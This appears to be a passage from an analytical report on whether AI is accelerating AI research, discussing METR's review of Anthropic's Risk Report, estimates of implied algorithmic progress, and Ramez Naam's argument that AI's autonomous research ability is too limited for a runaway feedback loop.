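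Anthropic said in August, in the public version of its Risk Report, that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

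METR saw no clear limit from algorithms, data or compute that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the possible limits had changed several times during the investigation, and it was not confident in this conclusion. AI companies are still adding staff and chips, so a doubled rate of progress does not mean that the feedback is self-sustaining.

The newsletter thezvi reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a smaller speedup, of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. It also quotes Cotra, now at METR, as saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

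### From capability growth to algorithmic progress

Capability can grow faster without algorithmic progress speeding up. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the jump in capability with Mythos may have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic might not be able to repeat. METR later said it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the longer acceleration. METR also warned that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that software or a language model can grade, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

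Suppose training compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3×, so effective compute grows 15×. If index scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, doubling their growth rate requires effective compute to grow 15², or 225×, a year. If training compute still grows 5×, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 45× a year.

| Growth of index scores, relative to before | Implied algorithmic progress per year |
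|---|---|
| 1× | 3× |
| 1.3× | 7× |
| 1.5× | 12× |
| 2× | 45× |

METR's public findings include no such estimate, and the higher figures are hard to believe. Part of the rise in scores may come from models using more compute for each answer, from training aimed at gradable tasks, or from a change in how much a given gain in efficiency raises the index. Separating these causes would require the data on compute and training that Anthropic redacted.

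Conversely, if developers ran short of chips, algorithmic progress could speed up while capability grew at the same rate as before.

### Naam's case against a runaway loop

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, expects rapid progress but argues that AI's feedback on its own development would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues implies that it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger.

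Naam's main evidence is that AI systems can do little research alone. According to OpenAI's figures for its internal research tasks, its models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. Based on benchmark scores, Naam would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to reach that success rate on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long.

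He acknowledges that the two kinds of task differ, so the factor of 16 is not a precise measure of how much benchmarks exaggerate. He also points out that in Anthropic's data, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none autonomously.

These findings are compatible with METR's estimate. METR was told that the acceleration at Anthropic came mainly from AI assisting researchers, and an assistant can save a lot of time even if someone has to correct it every 15 minutes. But the work people still have to do limits the speedup. If they had to do a quarter of the work at their old pace, research could be at most four times as fast, however capable the AI became at the rest.
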